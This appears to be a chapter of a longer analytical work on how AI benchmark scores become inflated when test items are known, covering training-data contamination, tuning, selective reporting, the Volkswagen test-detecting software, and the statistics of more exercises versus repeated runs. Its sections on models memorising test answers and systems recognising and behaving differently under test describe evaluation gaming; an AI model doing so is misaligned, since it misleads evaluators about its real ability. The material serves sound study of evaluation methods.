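Hernández-Orallo's claim that systems "will surely specialise on the first n exercises" holds only if developers know the list, or can work it out, and care about the score. Specialisation is little risk to a hospital that draws up a top-100 list from its own records, tells no vendor about it and tests three finished products. Its scores can still mislead about the omitted exercises, as with any top-n test.

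A public list of exercises need not ruin the results when little depends on them. Whiteson and colleagues point out that researchers still publish meaningful results on Mountain Car, although everyone knows the best solution, because they try not to use what they know. Hernández-Orallo also accepts that good faith and a large pool of exercises limit the problem somewhat.

The prediction looks much better where money or prestige is at stake. Under its rules, SPEC trusts testers to be honest, and it employs no independent auditor, yet an optimisation for one of its 43 programs appeared in many published results. CASC has banned stored information about individual problems since its early years, and it now also gives preference to new problems to combat "excessive tuning" towards old ones. A ban does not prove that the practice is common, but the organisers know the entrants well and evidently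 expect it.

A developer who has no rival to beat and wants a better product falls between these cases. Suppose this developer tests ten versions of the assistant on the same 100 requests and keeps the one with the highest score. As with the ten papers at the conference, choosing the highest of ten scores inflates the result. The inflation will probably be less than 7 points, since versions of one assistant tend to succeed and fail on the same requests, but it can grow if the developer keeps using the same 100 requests to choose new versions.

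## How much do real scores rise when test questions are predictable?

Once a test's questions are known, an AI system's score can exceed its real performance for three main reasons. The questions and answers may end up in the training data, which researchers call contamination. Developers may tune the system towards the test without training on its questions. They may also try many versions of the system, or many ways of running it, and publish only the best result.

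The published score looks the same in each case, but a new test helps to tell the cases apart. Suppose an evaluator replaces the 100 requests in the assistant's test with 100 new requests of the same kinds. An assistant that memorised the old answers will do worse. The luckiest of ten versions will probably do worse too, because its luck is unlikely to repeat. But an assistant tuned for those 100 kinds of request could do as well as before, and the evaluator would have to try other kinds to see how narrow it is. If the score falls, the evaluator can look for signs of memorisation by checking whether the assistant can recite the old requests.

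*Measuring what Matters* (2025), which gives advice on designing language model benchmarks, uses "contamination" more broadly, to include the gradual selection of methods that suit a popular benchmark. Below, "contamination" means only that test material was in the training data.

### Training on the test

In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) cheated on purpose to see how well their models could score. They used HELM-lite, a public set of ten tests, called scenarios, that range from medical exam questions to translation. They trained several small, old-fashioned language models on the test questions of nine scenarios, then tested them on all ten. Each model had at most 250 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns.

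The table compares one of these models, with 69 million parameters, to the best score on the public leaderboard on 1 May 2025.

| Scenario | Best leaderboard score | Cheating model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 80.9% | 88.5% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 86.3% | 86.5% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| OpenBookQA (held out of training) | 97.2% | 0.0% |

The small model beat the leaders on all nine scenarios it had trained on, including the six not shown here. On the tenth, OpenBookQA, it got nothing right. Each OpenBookQA question has four options, so always answering "A" would get about a quarter of them right. The model probably failed to give answers in the required form, so part of the drop may not reflect a lack of knowledge.

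Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst case and unlikely to mirror normal practice. It shows that a model can score high on public questions and still be useless at everything else, but it cannot measure how inflated ordinary models' scores are, because nobody trains a commercial model on test questions alone.

Lighter exposure to the test questions has a smaller effect. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after further training on 15,000 clean examples. It averaged 53.3% when the training data instead contained 10,000 clean examples and three copies of each benchmark. That gain of about 11 points would be enough to reorder most leaderboards. Still, the model failed almost half the questions after training on each one three times, so finding a test in the training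 data does not mean that the model has memorised it.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) examined an earlier stage of training, when a model learns from a huge amount of web text. The researchers added varying numbers of copies of the test questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, to that text. A single copy lowered a model's error below the level they extrapolated for unlimited training on clean text. Further training on fresh data weakened the effect. Fine-tuning on separate practice problems could lower the test score, because it overwrote what the model had memorised. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, and the researchers warn that the thresholds may shift for larger ones.

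The researchers in these experiments introduced the contamination themselves, so they know what caused the scores to rise. Outsiders rarely see the training data of commercial models and have to infer contamination from the scores.

### New questions of the same kind

One way to measure the rise is to write a second test as similar as possible to the first. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, a public set of school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Human writers saw three GSM8k problems as examples and wrote new ones without help from language models. After several rounds of checks, 1,205 problems remained, which the team named GSM1k and kept private.

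A lower score on GSM1k is evidence of inflation only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones in GSM8k, so the team matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones. Two older language models, trained only on data from before 2021 and therefore not on GSM8k, did about equally well on both sets.

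Other models' accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did about equally well on both sets. With 1,200 to 1,300 questions in each test, the standard error of the difference is nearly 2 points for a model that gets 70% right. Chance could therefore explain a drop of 2 or 3 points in one model, but it is unlikely to explain a drop of 8 points or a drop in almost every model in a family.

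Contamination seems to have been part of the cause. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old test questions tended to have larger drops. The squared rank correlation was only 0.36, so other causes, such as tuning, could also have contributed substantially. Selective publication is a less likely cause, because Zhang and colleagues ran both tests themselves with the same prompt for every model. Developers who report only their best prompt's score would therefore not affect the comparison, although their choice of which version of a model to release still could.

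The models with inflated scores still had some real ability. Phi-2's score dropped 6% on the new problems, which could not have been in its training data, but it still solved more than half of them.

A model that can solve 95% of new problems gains at most 5 points from memorising the old ones, so the small gaps at the top don't prove that the training data was clean. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a noticeable drop. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the company had protected only its largest model from contamination, and more likely that the model had become good enough for contamination not to matter. If this is right, memorised questions should inflate scores most on tests that are still hard.

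A newer comparison reports much larger gaps, but it is harder to interpret. In *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) test models on private questions generated from recent scientific papers, then publish the questions after one round of testing. In one type of question, the model puts shuffled sentences back in order. The researchers calculate a "rugged score" for each model from the gap between its results on public benchmarks and on the private questions. For a single pair of tests, the rugged score is 1 when the public result is three times the private one. Models in the Phi and Qwen families scored above 1, which the researchers interpret as overestimation by more than 100%.

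Putting sentences in order is a different task from answering the public benchmark questions, so a model could do worse at it even if its public scores weren't inflated. Some of the private results also seem to reflect flaws in the test. Qwen3-14B chose the correct order for sentences from computer science papers 4.7% of the time, compared with 31.0% for the smaller Qwen3-8B and 25% for guessing among four options. Phi-4-Reasoning, which works through a problem in writing before answering, scored 2.0%. The researchers had limited all answers to 50 tokens (a few dozen words), which may have cut it off before it reached an answer. GSM1k is better evidence about inflation because its new questions closely resemble the old ones.

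Developers can run an easier check themselves by deleting the test questions that also appear in the training data and scoring the model on the rest. *IronLLM* (2026) reports this check for a small language model on all the major benchmarks its developers used. On most of them the score changed by no more than 2.5 points, and on several it rose slightly. This is somewhat reassuring, but the developers were checking their own model, and any overlapping question their search missed would remain in the "clean" set.

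*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), a study of brain scan classification, warns that when a score stays the same after test items are deleted, people routinely misread this as evidence that the benchmark was sound. The unchanged score means that the deleted items were not inflating the result, but it does not rule out tuning, which affects the remaining items as much as the deleted ones.

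### OpenAI gives up on two coding tests

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to stop too. SWE-bench Verified, the Python test in Sharma and colleagues' comparison of coding agents, consists of 500 tasks that OpenAI published in 2024. In each task, a model has to repair a fault in an open-source program, given a description of the fault, and hidden tests check the repair.

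OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one of its two reasons. The programs, their faults and the human repairs are public, and many model developers train on such material. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task for up to 15 turns to try to draw out what they had memorized. Each model reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could do so from a task's ID number alone.

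A model that can recite a repair might have solved the task without remembering it, so better evidence comes from 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible but GPT-5.2 solved. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the real program had added such a parameter around version 4.1. If GPT-5.2 could have solved none of the 31 tasks without this sort of knowledge, the knowledge inflated its score by 6.2 points. It may also have helped with easier tasks, but OpenAI does not estimate the total inflation.

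The other reason for dropping the test was that faulty tasks lowered scores. Engineers audited 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks), mostly hidden tests that rejected correct repairs. If an honest solver could pass none of these, its score could not exceed 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Memorization could therefore raise a model's score while faulty tasks lowered it.

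OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice less than five months later, on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI gives the reason as broken tasks, about 30% of the total, rather than contamination. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI does not say how much of the rise was real.

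The best model may not have passed every task from its description alone. An automated audit found 27.4% of the tasks broken. About 4% of all tasks had tests that were too lenient, and about 23% had tests that were too strict or descriptions that were incomplete or misleading. If nobody could pass that 23% from the description alone, the highest possible score without other help would be about 77%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it would have to have passed some of them by guessing well, following the conventions of the surrounding code or remembering the original repair.

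### Where researchers looked for inflation and found little

If developers tuned their systems heavily towards particular benchmarks, the systems should look more capable on those than on others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a statistical model that puts 179 AI systems and 38 benchmarks on one scale. The model gives each system a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and predicts the score from the difference between them. On this scale, the best systems improved by about 0.55 units a year, and GPT-5 at its high setting (2.65) was 0.14 units ahead of o3 (2.51).

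The researchers called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one major AI company had published a score on it. They took nine such benchmarks and ten others, all from 2024 or later so that both groups would be about equally hard, and used each group separately to estimate every system's capability. The estimates from the optimized-for benchmarks were 0.12 units higher on average. At 0.55 units a year, that is two to three months of progress.

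To see whether chance could produce such a difference, they used a permutation test, repeatedly splitting the benchmarks into two groups at random and counting how often the difference was at least as large as the real one. This happened in 10% to 37% of the splits, depending on which benchmark they used to fix the scale, with an average of 22%. The difference is therefore not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

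This is the best evidence that benchmark-specific tuning and selective reporting together add little to the scores of major models. But with only 19 benchmarks, a moderate effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Whether a company reports a benchmark is also only a rough guide to whether it tuned for it. Contamination would mostly cancel out if the training data included public questions from both groups. When collecting data, the team favoured models that were not heavily optimised for a particular benchmark, which is sensible for measuring general progress but removes some of the most heavily tuned models. Google DeepMind, whose models are in the data, funded the work and employs two of the five authors.

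The same data contain weak evidence of specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while some Gemini models did the reverse. Anthropic may care more about programming, in which case its customers get the programming ability that the score indicates.

The other large body of contrary evidence comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Contestants receive test examples without the answers and submit predictions for all of them. Kaggle secretly divides the examples into a public part, whose score appears on a leaderboard immediately, and a private part, whose score decides the winner at the end. Contestants can submit repeatedly and keep whatever changes raise their public score. If this fits their systems to the public examples, their private scores should be lower than their public ones.

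*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared scores on public and private test examples in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. It found little or no sign of overfitting across all submissions. The best submissions possibly overfitted, but typically by less than 1% of accuracy. Most outliers can be explained by organisers not dividing the examples at random or by very small tests, such as one with 400 public examples and 100 private ones.

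The design isolates the effect of reusing a test unusually well. The answers stay secret, so contestants cannot train on them, and both parts usually come from the same source, so the private part is no harder. The effect was small, which is evidence against the assumption that a test stops giving reliable scores after a few hundred uses.

But the private score decides the prize on Kaggle, so contestants have a reason to avoid optimising for the public score. On a benchmark without a private part, optimising for the public score is how one wins. Kaggle's public and private parts also contain the same kinds of example, so comparing their scores cannot show whether a system would do worse on slightly different examples, as image classifiers did on Recht and colleagues' new photographs.

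Individual contestants do sometimes overfit. In a 2014 Kaggle competition about detecting the Higgs boson, a team led by the physicist Luboš Motl adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team came first on the public leaderboard but eighth on the final one, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). Its public score peaked sharply at certain settings where its private score did not. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows other competitions where the two scores diverged, but it selected those with the largest differences, so they cannot show how common the problem is.

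A change of rank is also weaker evidence than it looks, because noise alone can move a team several places when the leading scores are close together, as they were in the Higgs competition. *MS MARCO* (2021) reports that the top system on the public leaderboard of a search engine benchmark would be expected to come third or fourth on a private set of queries, depending on the measure. But the private set had only 45 queries, compared with 5,793 in the public one, so its ranking was much less certain.

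### School exams and car exhaust

Outside AI, the closest thing to a top-n test may be an American school exam. Each US state has a list of standards, the things pupils should know or be able to do, and its yearly exam can cover only some of them. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 penalized schools whose pupils did badly, so teachers had good reason to work out which standards would come up.

Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, examined results on individual questions in three states. A few standards regularly accounted for a large part of the marks, and the exams consistently left others out. Pupils did better on questions about standards that had made up a larger share of earlier exams. Jennings and Bearak take this as a sign that teachers concentrated on the predictable material.

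Only the topics were predictable, so the pupils had not seen the questions. They may have learned those topics properly, in which case their marks misled only about the topics the exams left out. The comparison does not prove that the teachers caused the difference, because exam writers may favour standards central to the subject, which pupils would know better anyway. Testing this would require changing an exam's emphasis without warning and seeing whether the advantage disappeared.

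The European Union used a more rigid test for cars. For many years it measured fuel consumption and exhaust by running each model on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds, which lasted about 20 minutes and was known to everyone in advance. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared the official carbon dioxide figures with records from cars in everyday use. Real emissions were about 9% above the official figures for new cars in 2001 and about 42% above them in 2015. In the meantime, governments had tied taxes and binding limits to the official figures. The council attributed much of the growth in the gap to car makers' increasing use of the leeway in the test rules, which is a form of tuning and was largely legal.

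In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on American roads with measuring equipment on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, although both had met it in laboratory tests on rollers. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road.

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in the Volkswagens recognised the official test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road. This is an example of Hernández-Orallo's "big switch", and the cause is beyond doubt because Volkswagen admitted it. From September 2017, new models in the European Union also had to pass a test on public roads,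 where traffic and routes vary, so software has no fixed sequence of speeds to recognise.

### Why the effect is sometimes huge and sometimes hard to find

Differences in stakes explain part of the range. Volkswagen could not sell its diesel cars in America without passing the test, while a Kaggle contestant who overfits the public score risks losing the prize. But the BMW had to pass the same test as the Volkswagens, so high stakes and a known test do not make cheating inevitable. Hernández-Orallo's "surely" is therefore too strong even under those conditions, at least for the extreme forms of specialisation.

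A larger test reduces how much the best score overstates a method's ability. When ten equally good methods take a test of 100 exercises, the best score is about 7 points too high, as in the example of the ten conference papers. With 10,000 equally good methods, it would be about 17 points too high. If the test also had 10,000 exercises, the excess would be less than 2 points. Real entries resemble one another, which reduces the effect, but their makers also learn from earlier scores, which can increase it.

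This fits the Kaggle results, where many tests had thousands of examples and the exceptions included some of the smallest tests. It is also a reason to worry about small tests even when their questions are secret. The organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition on abstract visual puzzles, acknowledged a risk of overfitting after about 10,000 scores had been reported on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

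Another factor is how easily a system can recognise a test exercise. The Volkswagen software could recognise the official test from only a few sensor readings because the test looked nothing like ordinary driving. GPT-5.2 could connect a coding task with the release notes of a real program because the task was taken unchanged from that program. A newly worded request is harder to recognise, although a developer can still prepare a system for that kind of request.

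Very few studies test a literal top-n rule, and none of those above does. HELM-lite, GSM8k and SWE-bench Verified are known lists, but nobody chose their questions by ranking a pool by probability. The school exams come closer because they repeatedly favoured the same standards, but how often a standard appears in an exam is not the same as how often people need it in life. The evidence therefore supports the claim that known tests can inflate scores, but does not show how much a top-n test would inflate them.

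A company with several suppliers could measure how much they specialise when they know what will be tested. It could give half of them a list of its 100 most common kinds of request and the other half only a general description of the work, and promise all of them a bonus for a high score on those 100 kinds. After a few months, it would test every system on both the listed and the unlisted kinds. It would then calculate how much more each group's scores had risen on the listed kinds than on the unlisted ones. The difference between the two groups would measure specialisation directly.

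## When results vary from run to run, should the budget buy more exercises or more runs?

Preparing for a test raises a score, but luck can raise or lower it. When scores vary from run to run, an evaluator can spend the budget on more exercises or on more runs of the same ones. Hernández-Orallo leaves open which is better.

The answer depends on what the score should describe and on what exercises and runs cost. In the simplest case, an evaluator draws exercises at random from a large pool to estimate Φ and pays only for runs.

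### Why one run of each exercise is usually best

Suppose the evaluator draws m exercises independently with probabilities p, runs the system r times on each, and averages all the scores. How far this average tends to fall from Φ depends on two variances. The between-exercise variance, B, is the average squared distance between an exercise's expected score and Φ. The within-exercise variance, W, is the variance of the score across runs of the same exercise, averaged over the exercises.

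Take a single exercise from the draw. Its expected score differs from Φ because the exercise is easier or harder than average, which contributes a variance of B. The average of its r runs also differs from its expected score by luck. Averaging r independent runs divides the variance of a single run by r, so luck contributes W/r. The two contributions add up, and averaging over m independent exercises divides the total by m:

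Variance of the mean = (B + W/r) / m.

More runs per exercise shrink only the W term, while more exercises shrink both terms. With N runs in total, m equals N/r, and the variance becomes (r·B + W)/N. This grows with r, so it is smallest when r is 1.

For example, let B be 0.16 and W be 0.05, and let the budget be 200 runs.

| Exercises | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.032 |
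| 100 | 2 | 0.043 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.065 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.091 |

With 20 exercises and ten runs of each, the standard error is almost three times as large as with 200 exercises and one run of each. More runs of the same 20 exercises could not bring it below 0.089, because those 20 might be unusually easy or hard. A test of 26 exercises, each run once, would be slightly more precise than the 200 runs on 20 exercises.

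The rule does not depend on these variances. When every score is 0 or 1, B and W always add up to Φ(1 − Φ), which is 0.21 here because Φ is 0.7. With one run per exercise, B and W affect the standard error only through their sum. Consider the assistant with an expected score of 0.9 on its 100 most common kinds of request and 0.5 on the rest. Most of the variation in its scores comes from luck, with W at about 0.165 and B at 0.04. The standard error is still 0.032 for 200 single runs, and it is 0.053 for 20 exercises run ten times each. Repeats increase the standard error less here, and they would not increase it at all if every exercise had the same expected score. But as long as new exercises are free, repeats never make the estimate of Φ more precise than new exercises would.

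Mauro Birattari reached this conclusion in 2004 for metaheuristics, which are general methods, often partly random, of searching for good solutions to problems such as delivery routing. The title of his technical report at the Université Libre de Bruxelles ends with "how many instances, how many runs?", where an instance is one problem to solve. Campelo and Wanner (2020), in *Sample size calculations for the experimental comparison of multiple algorithms*, credit the report with showing that researchers can estimate average performance most accurately by using as many instances as possible, with a single run on each if necessary. They described the field's usual practice at the time as an arbitrary number of repeats, typically 30 or 50.

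Campelo and Wanner think Birattari was right about the average but object that this approach reveals very little about how an algorithm behaves on each instance. Campelo and Takahashi (2018), in *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy*, had already objected that it rules out further analysis of specific aspects of performance. Their method bases the number of instances on the smallest difference between algorithms that would matter in practice, and the number of runs on how accurately the researcher wants to estimate the difference on each instance.

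The objection is fair, but ten runs do little to address it. If the assistant's success rate on a request is 0.7, ten runs estimate that rate with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Reducing the error to 5 points takes 84 runs of that one request. An evaluator who wants to find the assistant's weak spots may learn more by running 200 requests once each, grouping the results by subject, and looking for the subjects where the assistant fails most.

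Repeated runs also make it easy to overstate precision. Campelo and Wanner warn that the effective sample size is the number of instances, and that treating every run as a new instance is pseudoreplication. In the test with 20 exercises and ten runs of each, an evaluator who put n = 200 into the formula for independent draws would report a standard error of 3.2 points instead of the correct 9.1.

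### When a new exercise costs more than another run

Requests from a log cost almost nothing to use as exercises if a program can grade the replies. Coding problems that need new hidden tests cost more, as do medical questions that specialists have to write and check. When exercises are expensive, repeating some runs can be a sensible way to save money.

Let c_p be the cost of obtaining an exercise and c_g the cost of a run, including grading. Then m exercises with r runs each cost m(c_p + r·c_g). For a fixed budget, the variance of the mean is proportional to

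(B + W/r)(c_p + r·c_g) = B·c_p + W·c_g + r·B·c_g + W·c_p/r.

The first two terms on the right do not depend on r. The third grows with r and the fourth shrinks. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

r = √(W·c_p / (B·c_g)).

Suppose an exercise costs €10, a run costs €0.10 and the budget is €1,000. If B is 0.16 and W is 0.05, the formula gives 5.6 runs per exercise.

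| Runs of each exercise | Exercises the budget allows | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.046 |
| 6 | 94 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.043 |
| 30 | 76 | 0.046 |

Six runs per exercise improve on one by only about 8%, even though an exercise costs a hundred times as much as a run, and the customary 30 runs are about as good as one. An evaluator who misjudges the costs therefore loses little by choosing a moderate number of repeats. But if a specialist has to grade every reply for €5, the best r falls below 1, which in practice means a single run.

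### What repeats bought on 99 programming problems

The value of repeats depends on the ratio of W to B, which Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured for 16 language models in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They took the 100 newest free problems from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles with an automatic judge, and dropped one because some requests returned no response. Each model attempted each of the remaining 99 problems five times with each of two prompts, for a total of 15,840 runs. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, was 0.3 for nearly all the models.

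Unlimited repeats would remove the term W/r and leave B/m. Repeats can therefore reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1 + W/B compared with a single run of the same problems. Zhou and colleagues call this limit the variance ceiling. They calculated a median ceiling of 1.34 over 14 models, leaving out two whose settings were inconsistent or outside their control. The ceiling ranged from 1.05 for Qwen-Turbo to 1.71 for Gemini 3 Flash.

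The width of a confidence interval depends on the square root of the variance, so a ceiling of 1.34 means that repeats can narrow the median model's interval by at most 14%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the limit is 23%. Adding 34 problems to the 99 and running each once would narrow the median model's interval about as much as unlimited repeats of the original problems.

The limit is so low because chance had little effect on most problems. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of problems.

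Zhou and colleagues also applied the cost formula. Using their pooled ratio of W to B, 0.28, they calculated that repeat runs become worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. This calculation allows fractional values of r. If every problem must be run either once or twice, the second run is worthwhile only when a problem costs more than about seven times as much as a run. The five runs they used would be the best choice if a problem cost about 88 times as much as a run. Even if a problem cost ten times that, making 16 runs the best choice, staying with five would widen the interval by only 1.3%.

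These results come from one set of Python problems at one temperature. Studies of repeated attempts commonly use temperatures from 0.6 to 1.0, where results probably vary more between runs and repeats would be worth more. Repeats would also be worth more on problems of middling difficulty. The imaginary assistant with expected scores of 0.9 and 0.5 has a ceiling of about 5 because it doesn't reliably succeed or fail on any problem. The newest 100 problems are also not a random draw from a defined pool, so calling B a sampling error is an idealisation, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. They tested single answers, without tools or several rounds of work.

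Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, tested a system in which a language model plans four web searches and then answers a factual question from the documents it finds. They measured how much it helps the model to see the results of earlier searches when it plans the next one, using the difference in F1, a score for how well the words of an answer match those of the correct one. Chance affects both the search and the answer, and the questions also differ, so the variance has three parts. The researchers divided about 34 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in three ways.

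| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error (F1 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

In the table, "search" means a complete round of four queries. The design with the most questions had a standard error 33% lower than the design with five answers and 12.6% lower than the design with three searches. But it also required 5,435 search requests, compared with 2,128 for the five-answer design. It remains unclear how those two designs compare in monetary terms, even if searches are free, because discounts for repeated text lower the price of some tokens.

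Ning and colleagues also tried to reduce the randomness in answers by setting the temperature to zero. Repeated answers from the same documents then disagreed 3.4% of the time instead of 14.3%, but the standard error of the comparison was 2.38 points, almost the same as the 2.36 at temperature 0.7. Randomness in the answers evidently contributed little to the standard error. Changing the temperature also changes the system being tested, so a company whose customers will use an assistant at 0.7 needs to know how it performs at 0.7.

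*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found a similar pattern on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. At every budget, asking each question three times with the same prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design that used a small pilot study to decide what to vary. That design began by adding questions.

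### When to repeat runs

Everything so far assumes that the exercises stand for a larger pool, but sometimes they are the whole pool. A railway company may have 20 emergency procedures and want to know how well an assistant explains them. Because there are no other procedures, the between-exercise variance drops out of the formula, and the variance of the mean is W/(m·r). With W at 0.05, ten runs of each procedure give a standard error of 1.6 points. If someone had drawn the 20 exercises at random from a large pool, the same 200 runs would estimate the pool's mean with a standard error of 9.1 points.

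So a confidence interval means little until the evaluator says whether it applies to the list or the pool. Zhou and colleagues calculated both intervals for GPT-4.1, which passed 59.6% of its runs with the more detailed prompt. The 95% interval was 4.1 points wide for the 99 problems tested and 18.2 points wide for new problems of the same kind. Treating all 495 runs as independent gave a width of 8.6 points, which is wrong for either purpose. With the intervals for new problems, they could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking at the 95% level.

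For a fixed list, the evaluator may also care about each exercise separately. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) studies a language model that grades a given set of answers, with grades that vary from run to run. The aim is to divide a fixed number of runs among the answers so that the largest error on any single answer is as small as possible. New answers would not help, so the whole budget goes to repeated runs, with more for the answers whose grades vary more.

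Even on a fixed list, running every exercise the same number of times is usually wasteful. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a procedure that keeps sampling where results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. In an evaluation with 200 exercises and ten planned runs of each, the procedure removed 57% to 97% of the runs across nine settings, leaving an average of 0.3 to 4.3 runs per exercise, and led to equivalent overall conclusions.

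Repeat runs are also the obvious choice when every exercise in the pool has been used. If a company tests all 10,000 kinds of request, the only error left to reduce is the luck between runs. Messing's pool had 200 questions, 30 of which went into the pilot study. Once a test had used the other 170, asking each question only once could not reduce the error further. The pilot-guided design kept asking the same questions with differently worded prompts, and at the larger budgets its error was about half that of the ask-once strategy. Unlike identical repeats, reworded prompts average out any luck that comes from one particular wording.

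Another reason to repeat runs is that a user may need the system to succeed every time. In Zhou and colleagues' data, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 54.1% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 53.3%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 43.4% of the problems on all five runs, compared with 36.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Either model might suit someone who can check each answer and try again, but Sonnet looks like the better choice for someone who has to rely on the first answer every time a problem comes up. A test with only one run per problem could not have shown this difference.

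To estimate W, an evaluator has to run some exercises more than once, and two runs of each are enough to start with. If a system's success rate on an exercise is q, two runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the variance of a single run. W is therefore half the share of exercises on which two runs disagree. If an evaluator runs 100 exercises twice and the two runs disagree on 10 of them, the estimate of W is 0.05. If the average score is 70%, the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which leaves 0.16 for B. With only ten disagreements, the estimate of W could easily be off by a third.

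Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of this kind with two or three runs. When they estimated the ceiling from two or three runs on half of their problems and compared it with the other half, the typical error was 0.18 to 0.27. That is large next to a median ceiling of 1.34, but the estimate is still accurate enough for an evaluator to see that a hundred repeats would waste money.

Without repeated runs, random variation can be mistaken for a real effect. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied language models that judge which of two answers is better. A judge's verdict may change because someone reworded the prompt or because the judge ran again. As a check, the researchers gave one judge identical prompts under different labels, so wording could have no effect. With two runs per label, the usual measure still showed an effect of 0.041. A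 measure that used disagreements between repeated runs to subtract the random variation gave −0.005. In another comparison, this correction reversed which of two judges appeared more sensitive to wording.

### Using a few repeats to certify a score

A result from September 2026 seems at first to contradict the rule of one run per exercise. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) took recorded results for 16 model configurations on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. Each configuration had five runs on each of 880 tasks, giving 4,400 results per configuration. They then simulated an evaluator who could see only 1,100 of these and had to estimate the average of all 4,400.

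In their design, the evaluator looks at one random run of every task and a second run of 220 randomly chosen tasks. They compared this with picking 1,100 of the 4,400 results at random. At the same 95% confidence level, their design gave narrower intervals on average in 15 of the 16 configurations, and the median reduction in width was 30.6%.

The target in this experiment is a fixed set of 880 tasks. The winning design covers all of them, so its other 220 runs can only be repeats. The rival design picks results at random from the whole grid, which misses about 209 tasks on average and includes many others two or more times. The winning design therefore covers more exercises, as the rule recommends. Cheng and colleagues also tried skipping some tasks to allow extra repeats. At each of the four budgets where they did this, the intervals were wider than with random picks in all 16 configurations.

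The 220 repeats do help by showing how precise the score is. Suppose a model passes 40% of the tasks on all five runs and fails the rest on all five. One run per task then gives exactly the right score. But the evaluator cannot know this from single runs, because a model that passes each task on two of its five runs would produce the same kind of results. For that model, the observed score depends partly on luck. An interval that is valid for both models has to be wide enough for the second one. If the evaluator runs 220 tasks twice and sees hardly any disagreements, the evaluator can reject the second explanation and narrow the interval.

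An evaluator who draws exercises from a large pool does not need this extra evidence. Single-run scores already vary because of both the choice of exercise and chance differences between runs, and the ordinary standard error measures the two together. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about their intervals for new problems, which they could have calculated from one run per problem.

Repeats did not always help, even with a fixed target. On LiveCodeBench, going beyond 220 repeats brought little further gain. When each run could include up to two attempts by a coding agent, the new intervals were narrower than those from random picks in only 6 of 144 comparisons. With up to 1,000 responses per run, they were narrower in 27 of 528.

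### More runs of a top-n test

An evaluator who wants to measure performance on the top-n list itself can repeat runs, as on any other fixed list. But more runs don't reduce the score's bias as an estimate of Φ, which stays at (1 − C)(S − T).

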